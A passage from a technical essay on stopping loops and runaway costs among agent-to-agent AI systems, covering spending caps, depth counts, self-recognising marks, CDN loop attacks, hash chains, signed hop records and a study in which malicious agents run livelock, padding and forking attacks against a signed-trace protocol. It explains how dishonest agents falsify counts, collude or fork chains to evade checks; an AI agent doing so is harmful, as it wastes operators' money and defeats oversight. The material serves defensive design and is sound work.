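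An operator can nest its caps, for example at $20 a day for each peer agent, $50 for each outside operator, and $200 overall. A company with 10 agents could spend $200 a day under the peer caps alone, but the operator cap limits it to $50. Before running a task, the software reserves the money for it under all three caps. If any cap has too little left, the software refuses the task and cancels the other reservations. Modular's *rate limits* describes a two-level version for a model service, where a request succeeds only if it fits within both the customer's overall limit and the limit for that model.

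The operator cap works only if the receiving operator knows which agents belong together, so it should issue credentials to organisations, not to individual agents. Someone who can open accounts under many names can still get several allowances, and then only the overall cap limits their total. But once the overall cap is reached, the receiving operator has to refuse honest peers too. With the figures above, four operators can use up the whole $200. To protect an important partner, the receiving operator could reserve $50 for that partner and let everyone else share the other $150.

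The same idea works inside a single task. When one agent hands work to another, *Concordat* (2026), a system for running agents, deducts the new agent's share of the budget from the first agent's, so they cannot both spend it. If an operator reserves 20 cents for a peer's task, its agent might keep 5 cents for its own work and use 15 cents for 3 outward calls. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* had a serious bug. It accepted negative amounts, so an agent that handed over minus $10 would have increased its own budget by $10. The next version fixed this, but the bug shows why an operator should check that any amount in a request is a sensible number before doing arithmetic with it.

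### How to use a peer's claims

A peer's claimed count can be useful even though it may be false, because most peers are probably honest and a high count is a good reason to stop a chain early. A safe rule is to let a claim tighten a limit but never loosen one. The operator works out the limits it would set with and without the claim, and applies the lower one.

Several systems already follow this rule in part. SIP proxies must reduce any Max-Breadth value above their own maximum. In Zhang's runtime, an agent that delegates work can pass on or narrow its permissions, but cannot widen them. Lin warns against a related mistake, where a server trusts the customer name in a request without checking that the caller may use it. A peer could then claim to belong to a customer with a larger budget.

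Suppose an operator has a depth limit of 4 and allows 3 outward calls per task.

| Depth count received | What the operator does | Count on its outward calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Runs the task, allows up to 3 outward calls | The count received, plus 1 |
| 4 | Runs the task, allows no outward calls | None needed |
| 5 or more | Refuses the task | None needed |
| Missing | Runs the task, allows up to 3 outward calls, records the depth as unknown | 2, as a minimum |

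A peer gains nothing here by understating the count. If it writes 1 when the true depth is 4, it gets 3 outward calls, but any task without a count would get those too, and the operator has already decided that it can accept them.

If a task arrives without a count, the operator should treat its depth as unknown, because treating it as 0 would restart the chain's count. A task from another agent is at least one hop from the root, so the operator can write 2 on its outward calls, and the chain will still reach the limit if later agents count correctly. Logging the depth as unknown, rather than listing these tasks as root tasks, also lets the operator see how much of its traffic has no count.

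A stricter operator might allow no outward calls when the count is missing. This helps with outdated software but does little against a dishonest peer, which can write 1 and get the 3 calls. An operator that wants to be safe against liars has to set the same allowance for a missing count as for a count of 1, because otherwise a peer can loosen its limit by claiming 1.

If an agent upstream inflates the count, this rule makes the operator refuse honest work. But that agent could have ruined the task anyway, and believing a falsely high count makes only one job fail, whereas an operator that believes a falsely low count and has no other limits may pay for thousands of tasks.

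An operator can reduce the harm from inflated counts by accepting tasks with a count of 5 or more but allowing no outward calls for them. The chain still ends there, and the client gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The operator pays for one more task, which its spending caps already cover. It should also apply a claim only to the task that carries it. Otherwise, any peer could shut out a competitor by falsely reporting that the competitor had used up its budget.

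### A worked example: Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent is an AI agent from Nous Research. A plugin lets it call other A2A agents and take tasks from them. The settings and defaults below come from Nous Research's *A2A (Agent-to-Agent)*. The last two columns are inferred from how the settings work, not from tests.

| Setting | Default | What it probably stops | What it probably misses |
|---|---|---|---|
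| Request limit | 60 a minute per identity | Floods, even if the peer resets its depth count or starts new conversations | Expensive tasks and slow loops |
| Turn limit | 5 per context ID (20 at most) | Two agents that keep answering each other in one conversation | A peer that starts a new conversation |
| Separate token for each peer | Off until the operator issues tokens | A peer that changes its IP address to get a new allowance | One party that obtains several tokens |
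| Tools for calling other A2A agents | Off | Chains that continue through Hermes over A2A | Work that leaves by another route, such as email |
| Reply timeout | 300 seconds | Callers that wait forever | Work that goes on after the caller stops waiting |

The request limit and the turn limit cover different evasions. If two agents keep replying to each other in one conversation, the turn limit ends it after 5 turns, which cost 25 cents at 5 cents each. A peer that leaves out the context ID gets a new conversation and 5 new turns, but its requests still count towards its limit of 60 a minute. If each turn is one request, the peer can complete 12 five-turn conversations a minute, which again costs $180 an hour.

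How well the request limit works depends on the tokens, the passwords that peers send with each request. Nous Research recommends giving each peer its own token, and Hermes then applies its limits to the peer's name. If all peers share one token, Hermes identifies them by IP address. Ten honest agents behind one company's address would then share a limit of 60 requests a minute. One peer with ten addresses could send 600 a minute, or $1,800 of work an hour.

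Keeping the A2A tools off for incoming tasks is the strongest protection against long chains. Hermes can then answer a peer but can't pass the work to another A2A agent, regardless of the depth count. If an operator turns the tools on, one of them can send a task to every known peer with a particular skill. With 20 such peers, a single incoming task could cause 20 more. The documentation lists no limit on these outward calls.

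It also lists no spending cap and no limit on simultaneous tasks. An operator could set a spending cap with its model provider, on an account that only Hermes uses, and put a gateway that limits simultaneous tasks in front of Hermes. The provider's cap would apply to all peers together, so one peer could still use it up.

When an older version of Hermes forwarded tasks to another agent on the same machine, it named each conversation after a simplified form of the context ID and left out the peer. The IDs "ctx/exact" and "ctx-exact" therefore led to the same record, even if they came from different peers. Newer conversations keep the exact ID and the authenticated peer. Operators should count turns by both as well, because if they use the context ID alone, a peer that learns another's ID could use up the other peer's turns.

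### What local limits cannot do

Local limits protect each operator but don't limit the total across the network. If 100 operators each cap overall spending at $200 a day, a runaway chain that reaches all of them can cost $20,000 a day. No operator chose that figure, and none can see how much the chain has already spent. The maximum also rises with every operator that joins.

These limits also don't separate loops from genuine demand. A peer that sends 300 tasks in an hour might have 300 customers, or it might be sending the same question around in a loop. Both produce valid requests from an authenticated peer, at the same rate and cost. The operator has to inspect the tasks to find out whether its own work is coming back.

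Finally, a cap on a peer affects everyone who uses that peer. Suppose a travel company's agent serves 10,000 people, and one person's task gets stuck in a loop and uses up the $20 by mid-morning. The operator then refuses the other 9,999 until midnight. The operator can't set fair limits for individual users because it sees only the company's agent.

The company could help by labeling each request with its user. The operator might then allow $1 a day per label, within the company's $20, so the stuck task would cost $1 and leave $19 for everyone else. This follows the rule about claims, since the labels only divide the company's allowance, and a company that invents labels still can't spend more than $20. But the labels protect users only if the company applies them honestly.

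## Recognising one's own work when it comes back

An agent that recognises its own work can stop a loop the first time a task comes back. It adds a mark to every task it sends and looks for that mark in every task it receives. A spending cap stops a loop only after the loop has used up a budget, and a depth count works only if peers update it honestly. Marking tasks doesn't require other agents to count anything, but the mark must still be there when the task returns. Companies that run content delivery networks have used such marks for years and have found that they are easily lost.

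### Loops between content delivery networks

A content delivery network (CDN) keeps copies of websites on servers near the sites' visitors. When a server has no copy of a page, it forwards the request to an address that the website's owner has chosen. This is normally the website's own address, but an attacker can enter the address of another CDN server. If that server forwards the request back to the first one, the request loops.

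Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Forwarding-Loop Attacks in Content Delivery Networks*, tested 16 commercial CDNs and found all of them vulnerable to some form of this attack. Nine had a defence that worked as long as the loop stayed inside their own network. Akamai and Tencent counted hops in a header (a labelled line of data in a web request), apparently with limits of 12 and 6. Cloudflare, Fastly and five others looked for marks that their own servers had added.

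These defences failed when the loop also passed through a CDN that removed the headers. MaxCDN let its customers delete any header, so an attacker could erase every count and mark by including one MaxCDN server in the loop. CDN77, CDNlion, CDN.net and CDNsun, without being told to, overwrote Via, a standard header that Alibaba, CloudFront and Level3 used to detect loops.

The researchers then measured how much traffic a few requests could cause:

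| Experiment | What they sent | What resulted |
|---|---|---|
| Loop through Cloudflare, CDN77, MaxCDN and their own server | 1 request | 17,266 requests in just over 5 hours |
| Loop between CloudFront and their own server | 1 request | 3,096 requests in 156 seconds |
| Large file sent into 3 loops at once | About 3 MB | About 224 MB (74 times as much) |
| Compressed file sent into 1 loop | 1 KB | 17.7 MB (about 17,000 times as much) |

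The researchers had slowed the first loop on purpose, and it seems to have ended only because a connection failed. The second grew quickly because CloudFront resent unanswered requests after 30 and 60 seconds, and each retry started another loop. Agents that retry slow tasks could multiply a loop in the same way. In the last two experiments, they let requests circulate and then answered them with a file, which travelled back through every lap. The compressed file did the most damage because a CDN server unpacked it before passing it on.

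Eleven of the 16 CDNs required only an email address to open an account, and Baidu told the researchers that it had already seen a few real attacks. Akamai, however, said in CERT/CC's *Akamai Technologies, Inc. Affected* (2016) that it was confident its existing countermeasures were adequate. Cloudflare began adding its name to the Via header and rejecting any request that arrived with that name in it. But its engineer Sullivan warned in *Preventing Malicious Request Loops* that a single CDN that broke the rules would still leave all the others open to attack.

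### A mark or a shared count

Via also had a practical drawback. Some web servers stop compressing pages when a request contains it, as Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan, in *CDN Loop Prevention*, pointed out. The three worked for Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare, and in 2018 they proposed a separate header called CDN-Loop. Each CDN adds its own name to the list:

```
CDN-Loop: FooCDN, barcdn; host="foo123.bar.cdn"
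```

If FooCDN receives a request with this header, it knows that the request has probably been through its servers before.

Some engineers would have preferred a count. On a public mailing list that July, Kamp (2018) proposed a number that each proxy would lower by 1, with an error when it reached zero. Unlike a list of names, a number would not show outsiders how a website had arranged its CDNs. Jeffries (2018) replied that the web's existing Max-Forwards header came close, but that the standard let recipients ignore it on most requests. Nottingham (2018) objected that a count "requires all participants to actively process it", whereas a CDN can insert its own mark and look for it later. Kamp answered that one proxy that lowers the count is enough, as long as nothing in the loop removes the header.

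Kamp was right about that, but a mark stops a loop sooner. Suppose three proxies form a loop, the count starts at 12, and only one proxy lowers it. The loop ends after 36 messages, or after 3 if that proxy looks for its own mark instead. A mark is also harder to defeat, because a peer has to delete or alter it, whereas it can defeat a count just by raising it. But a count also stops long chains that never return to the same place, which a mark can't do, so agent operators have good reason to use both.

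The mark won, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published CDN-Loop as RFC 8586 in April 2019. In it, Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan (2019) are frank about three weaknesses:

- The header works only if every server along the way preserves it. A CDN that lets customers remove it can still serve as a tool for attacking other CDNs, including those that follow the standard.
- Any client can write the header, so its contents are not trustworthy. Someone could add FooCDN's name to an honest request to make FooCDN refuse it.
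- A CDN could sign the header's contents, but the standard neither requires this nor defines how to do it.

### A mark that only its maker can create

An agent can solve the forgery problem without waiting for a standard signature, because the agent that makes a mark is also the one that checks it. A message authentication code is enough, and the agent never has to share the key. The procedure could be as follows:

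1. When the agent sends out a task, it takes the ID of the task it is working on and today's date, and computes a code from them with its secret key.
2. It puts the ID, date and code in the message's metadata, next to any marks that came with the task it is working on.
3. When a task arrives, the agent recomputes the code for every mark in the message. If one matches and the date is recent, the work began with a task of its own.

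In the travel example, the planner's mark might look like this, with the code shortened:

```json
"metadata": { "marks": ["t-58.2026-12-05.9f3a61c2"] }
```

Suppose the visa agent can't answer its question and asks the planner, which advertises a skill in travel questions. P, F and V are the marks of the planner, the flight specialist and the visa agent.

| Step | Message | Marks | What the receiver does |
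|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner to flight specialist | P | Finds no mark of its own, accepts |
| 2 | Flight specialist to visa agent | P, F | Finds no mark of its own, accepts |
| 3 | Visa agent to planner | P, F, V | Recognises P, stops the loop |

The planner stops the loop after 3 messages, even if another agent has reset the depth count. If the flight specialist deletes P but still adds F and checks for it, the loop lasts one message longer, because the flight specialist recognises F when the planner calls it again. But if the flight specialist deletes every mark and adds none, no agent in the loop sees its own mark, and the loop continues. One MaxCDN server had the same effect on the other CDNs.

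Agents are likely to lose marks more often than CDNs do. Web proxies generally pass on headers they don't recognise, but an A2A agent writes a new message for each task it creates. The mark disappears unless the agent's software copies it into the new message, so operators have to agree in advance to copy marks. Copying is simpler than counting, and a peer can copy marks without understanding them.

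The code prevents other agents from inventing a mark but not from copying one. The flight specialist could attach P to an unrelated task for the visa agent. If the visa agent then asked the planner for help with that task, the planner would see P and might refuse legitimate work. The planner can limit this risk by accepting P as evidence of a loop only while task t-58 is open and for a short time afterwards.

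Some tasks come back for good reasons. For example, the visa agent might need to ask the planner for the traveller's nationality. Since the mark identifies the original task, the planner could allow two such returns per task and count them against that task's budget.

Privacy was another objection to CDN-Loop. Thomson (2018) asked whether the proposal lacked privacy considerations, and Ludin and colleagues acknowledge that the header can reveal server names and the number of hops inside a CDN. A mark with a random task ID need not name its maker, but the length of the list still roughly indicates the depth of the chain. Proving the depth would require a signed record from each agent on the chain.

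Chen and colleagues built a related mark for CDNs. The mark was a header whose name their software created by encrypting a keyword together with a random number, so an attacker could not write a rule to delete it by name. They noted that this fails if a CDN passes on only the headers on an approved list. An agent that copies only the metadata it recognises would drop a disguised mark for the same reason.

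### Matching the content of a task

If a peer removes the mark, the agent can still compare incoming tasks with the ones it sent. The method that needs the least computation is to store a hash of each outgoing task and check whether any incoming task has the same hash. This works when software forwards text unchanged, but a language model usually rewrites a task before passing it on, and even a small change produces a completely different hash. For example, "Does this traveller need a visa for Japan?" might come back as "Check Japanese entry rules for the passenger below."

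Some details, such as a booking number, a travel date or an attached file, have to survive the rewriting because the next agent needs them to do the work. An agent can fingerprint those details instead, which will probably catch many accidental loops. A dishonest peer could still avoid detection, for example by adding an irrelevant detail or changing the file slightly.

The agent can also match tasks by meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent treats an incoming task as a possible loop if its list is close enough to that of a task it sent out. This can catch rephrased tasks, but it also flags separate requests from customers who want the same thing, such as the many people who ask a travel company about visas for Japan.

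When loops are rare, even a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 tasks arrive in a day and 10 of them are loops. If the detector catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 1% of the legitimate tasks, it raises about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. An operator that refused every flagged task would turn away about 100 legitimate tasks to stop 9 loops. It would do better to accept the flagged tasks but make no outward calls for them, as it can with tasks whose depth count is too high.

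### Matching the timing

Timing can reduce the number of comparisons. If each agent in a loop waits for the next one's answer, the task must come back while the first agent's call is still open. The agent therefore only needs to compare an incoming task with its open calls. An agent that makes 60 calls a minute, each lasting 5 minutes, has about 300 open at any time but makes 86,400 in a day. Checking only the open calls means 288 times fewer comparisons, which leaves far fewer chances of a false match.

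Timing is weak evidence by itself, because a busy agent always has calls open. It also misses loops where each task ends before the next begins, as when two agents answer each other's failures with new requests. The operator can catch these by keeping recent calls on the list for a few minutes after they end.

Open calls also give the operator another way to end a loop. Nine of the CDNs that Chen and colleagues tested cancelled a forwarded request when the sender closed its connection. If every server in a loop does this, one server's timeout sets off a series of cancellations that catches up with the request and ends the loop. The other seven CDNs did not cancel the request, and a single one of them was enough to keep a loop running. An agent should likewise cancel the tasks it has created when its client cancels the original, though it can't make its peers do the same.

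### Remembering recent correspondents

Email programs had a similar problem with out-of-office replies, because two automatic responders can keep answering each other. Moore (2004) recommends two defences in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, the standard RFC 3834. A responder should label its replies as automatic and not answer messages labelled that way. It should also record whom it has answered and not send anyone the same out-of-office reply more than once in several days, with 7 days as the default. This record works even if the other side strips the label. Moore acknowledges that attacks remain possible because senders can forge email addresses, which is less of a problem for agents that authenticate their callers.

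*Sieve Email Filtering* (Showalter and Freed, 2008) describes how software can remember the replies it has sent. It can store a hash of the reply and the recipient's address, and it must have room for at least 1,000 replies. If a reply quotes the subject of the incoming message, the software must compare the template before filling in the subject. Otherwise, a sender who changed the subject each time would always get a new reply. If two messages from one person call for different replies, the software must send both rather than treat the second as a repeat.

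An agent can record its own actions instead of the peer's wording. The visa agent might record that a request from the flight specialist made it check the rules for a French citizen going to Japan. If the same peer causes the same check again within 10 minutes, the visa agent can return the earlier answer, however the peer phrased the request. Mistaking a new request for a repeat does little harm here, because visa rules rarely change in 10 minutes. Seat prices change more often, so a flight agent would need a shorter window.

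If the first request is still unfinished, the agent should refuse the repeat or reply that it is already working on the question. It must not make the repeat wait for the first answer, because in a loop the first request may be waiting for the repeat, and then neither would finish.

### The loop detector in Microsoft's toolkit

Existing software can look for loops in other ways. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Governance Toolkit, a free set of tools for controlling AI agents. One, ConversationGuardian, monitors messages between agents for escalating language, offensive intent such as plans to steal data, and feedback loops. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Injection Detection & Input Security*, the tool combines these signals into a score from 0 to 1. It warns at 0.4, pauses the agent at 0.6 and ends the conversation at 0.8.

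A second tutorial, Microsoft's *A2A Conversation Policy & Feedback Loop Prevention*, applies the detector to A2A with different values and some different setting names, so operators should check which settings their version accepts.

| Setting | General tutorial | A2A tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Retries before it breaks a loop | 3 | 5 |
| Period in which it looks for loops | 300 seconds | 60 seconds |
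| Turns before it ends any conversation | 30 | Not listed |
| Threshold for escalation | A score of 0.6 | 3 escalating messages |

In both tutorials, the detector receives a conversation ID, the names of the sender and receiver, and the text of the message, but no mark, task history or list of open calls. It first reverses substitutions such as "byp4ss" for "bypass" or Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, then compares the text with known patterns. This helps it detect disguised words, but not a task that has been reworded.

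The A2A tutorial tests loop detection with six messages in one conversation, each telling the worker agent to "Try again harder!" and that it "MUST complete this task!" The detector should end the conversation by the sixth. In the travel example, the agents would ask polite questions, and each pass through the loop could start a new conversation. ConversationGuardian would probably miss this loop because no conversation would get near 30 turns.

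The toolkit's canary tokens come closer to a self-made mark. These are unusual strings that an operator can plant in its agent's instructions, and the toolkit checks incoming text for them to find out whether the instructions have leaked. The operator could also plant such a string in the text of outgoing tasks. The string would remain if a peer dropped the metadata but forwarded the text, though a model that rewrites the task may well leave it out. If all these checks miss a loop, it continues until it reaches the peer's request limit or spending cap.

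## Signed hop records: making a claimed depth checkable

A signed hop record is an agent's signed statement that it passed a specific task to a specific next agent. If every agent on a chain adds one, the receiver can count the records to find the depth instead of trusting a claimed number. In the travel example, the visa agent would receive one record from the planner and one from the flight specialist, so its task is at depth 2.

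This requires a signature from every agent on the chain. An older method takes less computation because it needs only one signature, from the agent that starts the chain, and protects the count with hashes.

### Hash chains from wireless routing

In an ad hoc wireless network, devices forward each other's messages without base stations. To find a route, a device broadcasts a request with a hop count, and every device that forwards the request adds 1. Devices choose short routes over longer ones, so a malicious device can lower the count to attract traffic and read it. An agent can under-report its depth in the same way.

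Two groups published similar defences in 2002. One was SEAD, which Hu, Johnson and Perrig (2003), in *SEAD*, later described in full. The other was SAODV, by Guerrero Zapata and Asokan (2002), in *Securing Ad hoc Routing Protocols*. SAODV is easier to adapt to agents because the sender creates a new hash chain for each request. With a maximum of 5 hops, it could work like this:

1. The planner picks a secret random number, h0, and hashes it five times to get h1, h2, h3, h4 and h5.
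2. It signs the task ID, the maximum of 5 and the end value h5. These travel unchanged with the task.
3. It sends the flight specialist a count of 1 and the value h1.
4. Every agent that creates a further task adds 1 to the count and hashes the value once.
5. An agent that receives a count of n hashes the value 5 − n more times and compares the result with the signed h5.

Suppose the visa agent passes part of its question to an embassy's agent.

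| Message | Count | Value | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner to flight specialist | 1 | h1 | Hashes 4 more times, gets h5 |
| Flight specialist to visa agent | 2 | h2 | Hashes 3 more times, gets h5 |
| Visa agent to embassy agent | 3 | h3 | Hashes 2 more times, gets h5 |

To write 1 instead of 3, the visa agent needs h1. It has only h2, and nobody knows a feasible way to reverse a sound hash function. If it sends h2 with a count of 1, the embassy agent hashes four times, ends up one step past h5 and refuses the task.

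The method also exposes some honest mistakes. Software that restarts its count after a crash but still sends the current hash fails the receiver's check. The method also takes little computation. Hu and colleagues estimated that hashing was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than signing, which was important for battery-powered devices.

### What a hash chain leaves open

The visa agent can still forward the count of 2 and the value h2 unchanged. The embassy agent's check then succeeds, even though the chain is one hop longer than it appears. Hu and colleagues call this same-distance fraud, and Guerrero Zapata and Asokan concede that it limits their method's effectiveness.

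Colluders can hide more than one hop each. If the flight specialist gives h1 to an agent at depth 4, that agent can send out tasks that seem to be at depth 1. A dishonest agent in a loop doesn't need a partner. When the task comes back to the flight specialist at depth 4, the specialist still has h1 from the first lap, so it can send out h2 again with a count of 2. If it does this on every lap, the count never reaches the limit.

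The hashes don't prevent inflation either, because any agent can hash a value more often than it should. They also don't limit fan-out: an agent can put the same h3 on 100 tasks, and all of them pass.

Hu and colleagues found a remedy for same-distance fraud. In their hash tree chain, every step contains separate values for the different devices. A device must send the value that matches its own identity, which it can only compute by moving one step along the chain. In large networks, each device gets a combination of values instead, and an attacker might collect the right combination from its neighbours. In one example, an attacker had a 0.17% chance of success per attempt. If devices waited for three matching announcements before changing a route, the attacker would succeed about once every 6.74 years. The scheme needs an agreed numbering of all participants, which would be hard to maintain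 for A2A agents that can call peers unknown to the planner. It also doesn't stop colluders from sharing earlier values.

Guerrero Zapata and Asokan also mentioned having each device sign the message together with the address of the next device. They thought this would take a lot of computation and probably not be feasible on 2002 hardware. For an agent that already spends 5 cents and several seconds on a language model, a signature adds little money or time.

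### Records that name the next recipient

The internet's routing system already has a standard of this kind. The more than 75,000 networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach and through which other networks. BGP has no built-in way to check that this list of networks is true. *BGPsec Protocol Specification* (Lepinski and Sriram, 2017) defines an extension in which each network adds its number to the list, then signs the list together with all earlier signatures and the number of the next network. A network that sends an announcement to ten neighbours must therefore sign ten versions.

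The same design would give the embassy agent these records:

| Record | Signer | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | I passed task t-58 to the flight specialist |
| 2 | Flight specialist | I received record 1 and passed the task to the visa agent |
| 3 | Visa agent | I received records 1 and 2 and passed the task to the embassy agent |

Suppose the visa agent deletes record 2 to make the chain look shorter. The embassy agent then sees that the planner passed the task to the flight specialist and that the visa agent passed it on, but there is no record of how the visa agent got it. To close the gap, the visa agent would need a record in which the planner names it as the recipient, and only the planner can sign that record.

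If the records didn't name recipients, the visa agent could drop record 2 without being detected. Record 1 would show only that the planner had handled t-58, so the planner and the visa agent would look like a complete chain of two. Naming the recipient also prevents same-distance fraud. If the visa agent forwards records 1 and 2 without adding its own, the last record names the visa agent as recipient, so the embassy agent can see that a record is missing.

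In BGPsec, a network's signature means only that it received an announcement and chose to pass it on. The network may not have checked the earlier signatures, so each receiver has to check the whole chain. Since a very long chain could be an attempt to overload the receiver, Lepinski and Sriram advise starting with the checks that take the least computation. An agent with a depth limit of 4 can likewise refuse a chain of 40 records before verifying any signatures.

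A standard for agents should measure depth by counting the signed records, not by adding up a number in each one, as BGPsec does to measure path length. That number, called pCount, is usually 1, but some servers that only relay announcements are allowed to set it to 0. A dishonest network could also write 0 to make its route look shorter, and networks two or more hops away can't tell whether the 0 is legitimate.

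BGPsec can't detect collusion. If a partner receives the task at depth 4, the flight specialist can sign a false record that it passed the task to the partner directly, and the partner can then continue from depth 2. The planner's record stays in the chain, so the two can hide only the hops between them. An agent that receives the same task twice can hide hops alone, by continuing from the shorter chain.

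| What the peer does | Hash chain | Records that name the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the count | Receiver notices | Receiver notices |
| Forwards the count unchanged | Receiver accepts | Receiver notices |
| Reuses an earlier value or chain, its own or a colluder's | Receiver accepts | Receiver accepts |
| Creates 100 branches | Receiver accepts | Receiver accepts |
| Inflates the count | Receiver accepts | Receiver accepts if the peer passes the task between identities of its own |
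| Starts a new chain | Receiver accepts | Receiver accepts |

BGPsec also shows how hard it is to get such a system adopted. Eight years after it became a standard, no network used it in production, according to APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025). Signatures need more processing and memory than many routers have, and early adopters gain little because an announcement continues unsigned once it reaches a network without BGPsec. Router support was also poor. When SIDN Labs tested five software routers, one crashed after receiving a signed announcement from another.

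The regional registries that allocate internet addresses are now introducing a lighter check, called ASPA. Each network publishes a list of its providers, and others use the lists to judge whether a path is plausible. Three of the five registries began supporting the lists in or after November 2025, and APNIC (2026) expected the other two to follow by the end of 2026. Processing load is less of a concern for agents than for routers, but a peer that drops the records would break the agents' chain in the same way.

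### A protocol for AI agents

In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (November 2026), Laws, Lazou and colleagues at Northeastern University present a design for agents that combines signatures with hash links. In their setting, a task moves through a single line of agents. The user sends it to the first agent, which does the part it can and passes the rest on. The last agent returns the result to the user.

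In the travel example, the message from the flight specialist to the visa agent would contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Task ID | t-58 | User |
| Deadline | 14:00 | User |
| Allowed agents | Planner, flight specialist, visa agent | User |
| Timestamp | 13:42:07 | Sender |
| Step number | 2 | Sender |
| Sender and recipient | Flight specialist, visa agent | Sender |
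| Result of this step | Two possible flights | Sender |
| Remaining work | Check the visa rules | Sender |
| Hash of the previous message | 7be1... | Sender |

The sender signs a hash of the whole message. It then adds the message to the trace, a list of all signed messages since the user's first one, and sends the trace to the next agent. The user's message has step number 0, so the step number equals the depth.

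Each message includes a hash of the one before it. If the visa agent edits the planner's message, the planner's signature no longer matches. The hash in the flight specialist's message doesn't match either, and the visa agent can't correct it without the flight specialist's key.

Before an agent accepts a task, it checks the following:

1. **Signatures.** The sender's signature is valid. In the stricter mode, the agent verifies every signature and hash link in the trace.
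2. **Names.** The message names the right sender and recipient, and the user has allowed both.
3. **The user's terms.** The user signed the first message, and nobody has changed the task ID, the deadline or the list of allowed agents since.
4. **Time and order.** The deadline has not passed, the timestamp is plausible, and the step number matches the message's position in the trace.
5. **Repeats.** The agent has not already accepted the same step of the same task.

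The fourth check makes the depth verifiable only in the stricter mode. If the agent verifies just the last signature, the sender could have invented the messages in the middle. Laws and colleagues recommend the stricter mode as the default because verifying signatures takes negligible time compared with calling a language model.

A dishonest agent can still fork the chain by signing different messages for the same step, which is called equivocation. Suppose the flight specialist signs two different messages with step number 2 and sends them to different agents. Both traces are valid, and neither recipient knows about the other. If an auditor later obtains both messages, the signatures prove that the flight specialist cheated, because an honest agent signs only one message for each step.

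The auditor may get the traces of both branches from the user, who receives two results for one task. If one branch never returns a result, the auditor can ask all allowed agents for their traces. Laws and colleagues say that their protocol is guaranteed to detect forks but can't prevent them. Detection may come too late for an operator that wants to limit costs, because an agent could send out 100 versions of step 2, and the agents that received them would do the work before anyone compared the traces.

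The protocol can also handle tasks that split into parallel branches if messages refer to the messages they follow instead of having step numbers. But honest agents will then also sign several messages that follow the same one, so two such messages no longer prove cheating. Detecting excessive branching would need a separate rule, such as a user-signed limit on the number of branches.

Some operators may object to how much the trace reveals. The visa agent would learn who the planner is and what the flight specialist found, both of which A2A normally hides. The flight specialist's operator might not want to reveal its customers to the visa agent. A record containing only hashes of the results and the remaining work would reveal less, but it would still have to name the agents.

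### The livelock attack

Laws and colleagues first tested what a single malicious agent could do without these protections. They used AgentNet, an existing system for decentralised agents, and teams of four agents that had to combine scattered information to solve a puzzle. They gave each team 20 tasks, ran each task five times, and picked the malicious agent at random.

In the livelock attack, the malicious agent repeatedly sends the task to an honest agent with instructions to send the results back. When the agents used GPT-6.1 Sol, the attack increased the number of hops from about 3 in a normal run to about 36 (12.3 times as many), and input tokens from about 24,000 to about 86,000 (3.5 times as many).

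The table compares the four attacks meant to waste time or money. The averages include only the 63% to 69% of runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. The last column comes from a later test of the defence.

| Attack | Hops | Input tokens | Did the receiver's checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livelock | 12.3 times | 3.5 times | No |
| Declaring itself the coordinator of all work | 12.3 times | 5.8 times | Yes |
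| Always choosing the least capable agent | 6.7 times | 3.7 times | No |
| Padding the task with extra text | 1.4 times | 7.7 times | Yes |

The checks missed the livelock because it breaks none of the protocol's rules. Each message has a valid signature and a new step number, and the loop can continue until the deadline. The user signs a deadline and a list of allowed agents, but no maximum depth.

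A step limit would be easy to add. The user could sign a maximum of 10 steps, and each agent would refuse any message with a higher step number. The average livelock would then end after 10 hops instead of 36.

Together with the check for repeats, this would also limit the damage from forks. Suppose the user allows one malicious agent and three honest ones. Each honest agent accepts each step number only once, so together they accept at most 30 messages numbered 1 to 10, plus perhaps the user's first message. This holds even if the malicious agent forks the chain or has outside help, because each honest agent relies on its own list of accepted steps. Accepting each step number only once wouldn't work for branching tasks, where an agent may have good reason to accept two tasks at the same depth.

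A depth limit would do little against padding, which multiplied the tokens by 7.7 with hardly any extra hops. In the experiment, the checks caught the padding because the malicious agent had changed the user's signed task. It could probably have avoided detection by putting the extra text in its own result, which it is free to write. Only a cap on tokens or spending would reliably limit the cost.

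### What the auditor can find afterwards

To detect attacks that follow the rules, Laws and colleagues use an auditor. It first verifies the signatures and hash links, then gives a language model a summary of each step, along with the number of hops and the total time. The model flags one agent as malicious.

Across 13 kinds of attack, the receivers' checks and the auditor together identified the malicious agent 98% of the time. The auditor found that agent in every livelock run, in 92% of the runs where it always chose the least capable agent, and in 83% of the runs where it passed on a false intermediate result. An audit took about 3 seconds.

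For the four kinds of attack that the receivers' checks caught, a case counts as correct in the 98% figure if the malicious agent was one of two suspects. When an agent rejects a message, an outsider can't tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the recipient is falsely accusing it, so the protocol treats both as suspects. If one agent keeps appearing in such pairs, a reputation system could eventually single it out.

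Laws and colleagues tell the auditor that exactly one agent is an adversary and require it to name one even if none looks malicious. They intend the auditor for cases where a user already suspects a problem, so they didn't measure false alarms. On an honest trace, it would accuse an innocent agent. The results show that it is good at choosing among suspects, but not that it could monitor ordinary traffic, where nearly every trace is probably honest.

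The guarantees also assume that users are honest, malicious agents don't collude, and everyone trusts the auditor. These assumptions may not hold between competing companies. If the flight specialist colludes with a later agent, it can sign a second message that names its partner as the recipient. The partner can then continue from the shorter trace, just as colluding networks can with BGPsec. The auditor can prove the fork only if it also obtains the flight specialist's other message.

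### Every signer needs its own key

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026), a study at the Norwegian university NTNU, shows what can go wrong when agents share a key. It simulates a health insurance claim with four participants that communicate through A2A. A client starts the claim, and a patient's agent passes it to a hospital's agent, which passes it to the insurer's agent.

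The sender signs each request with its own key. A message authentication code protects the patient's permission, which includes the maximum claim amount, as it travels along the chain. All agents that create or check this code share one secret key.

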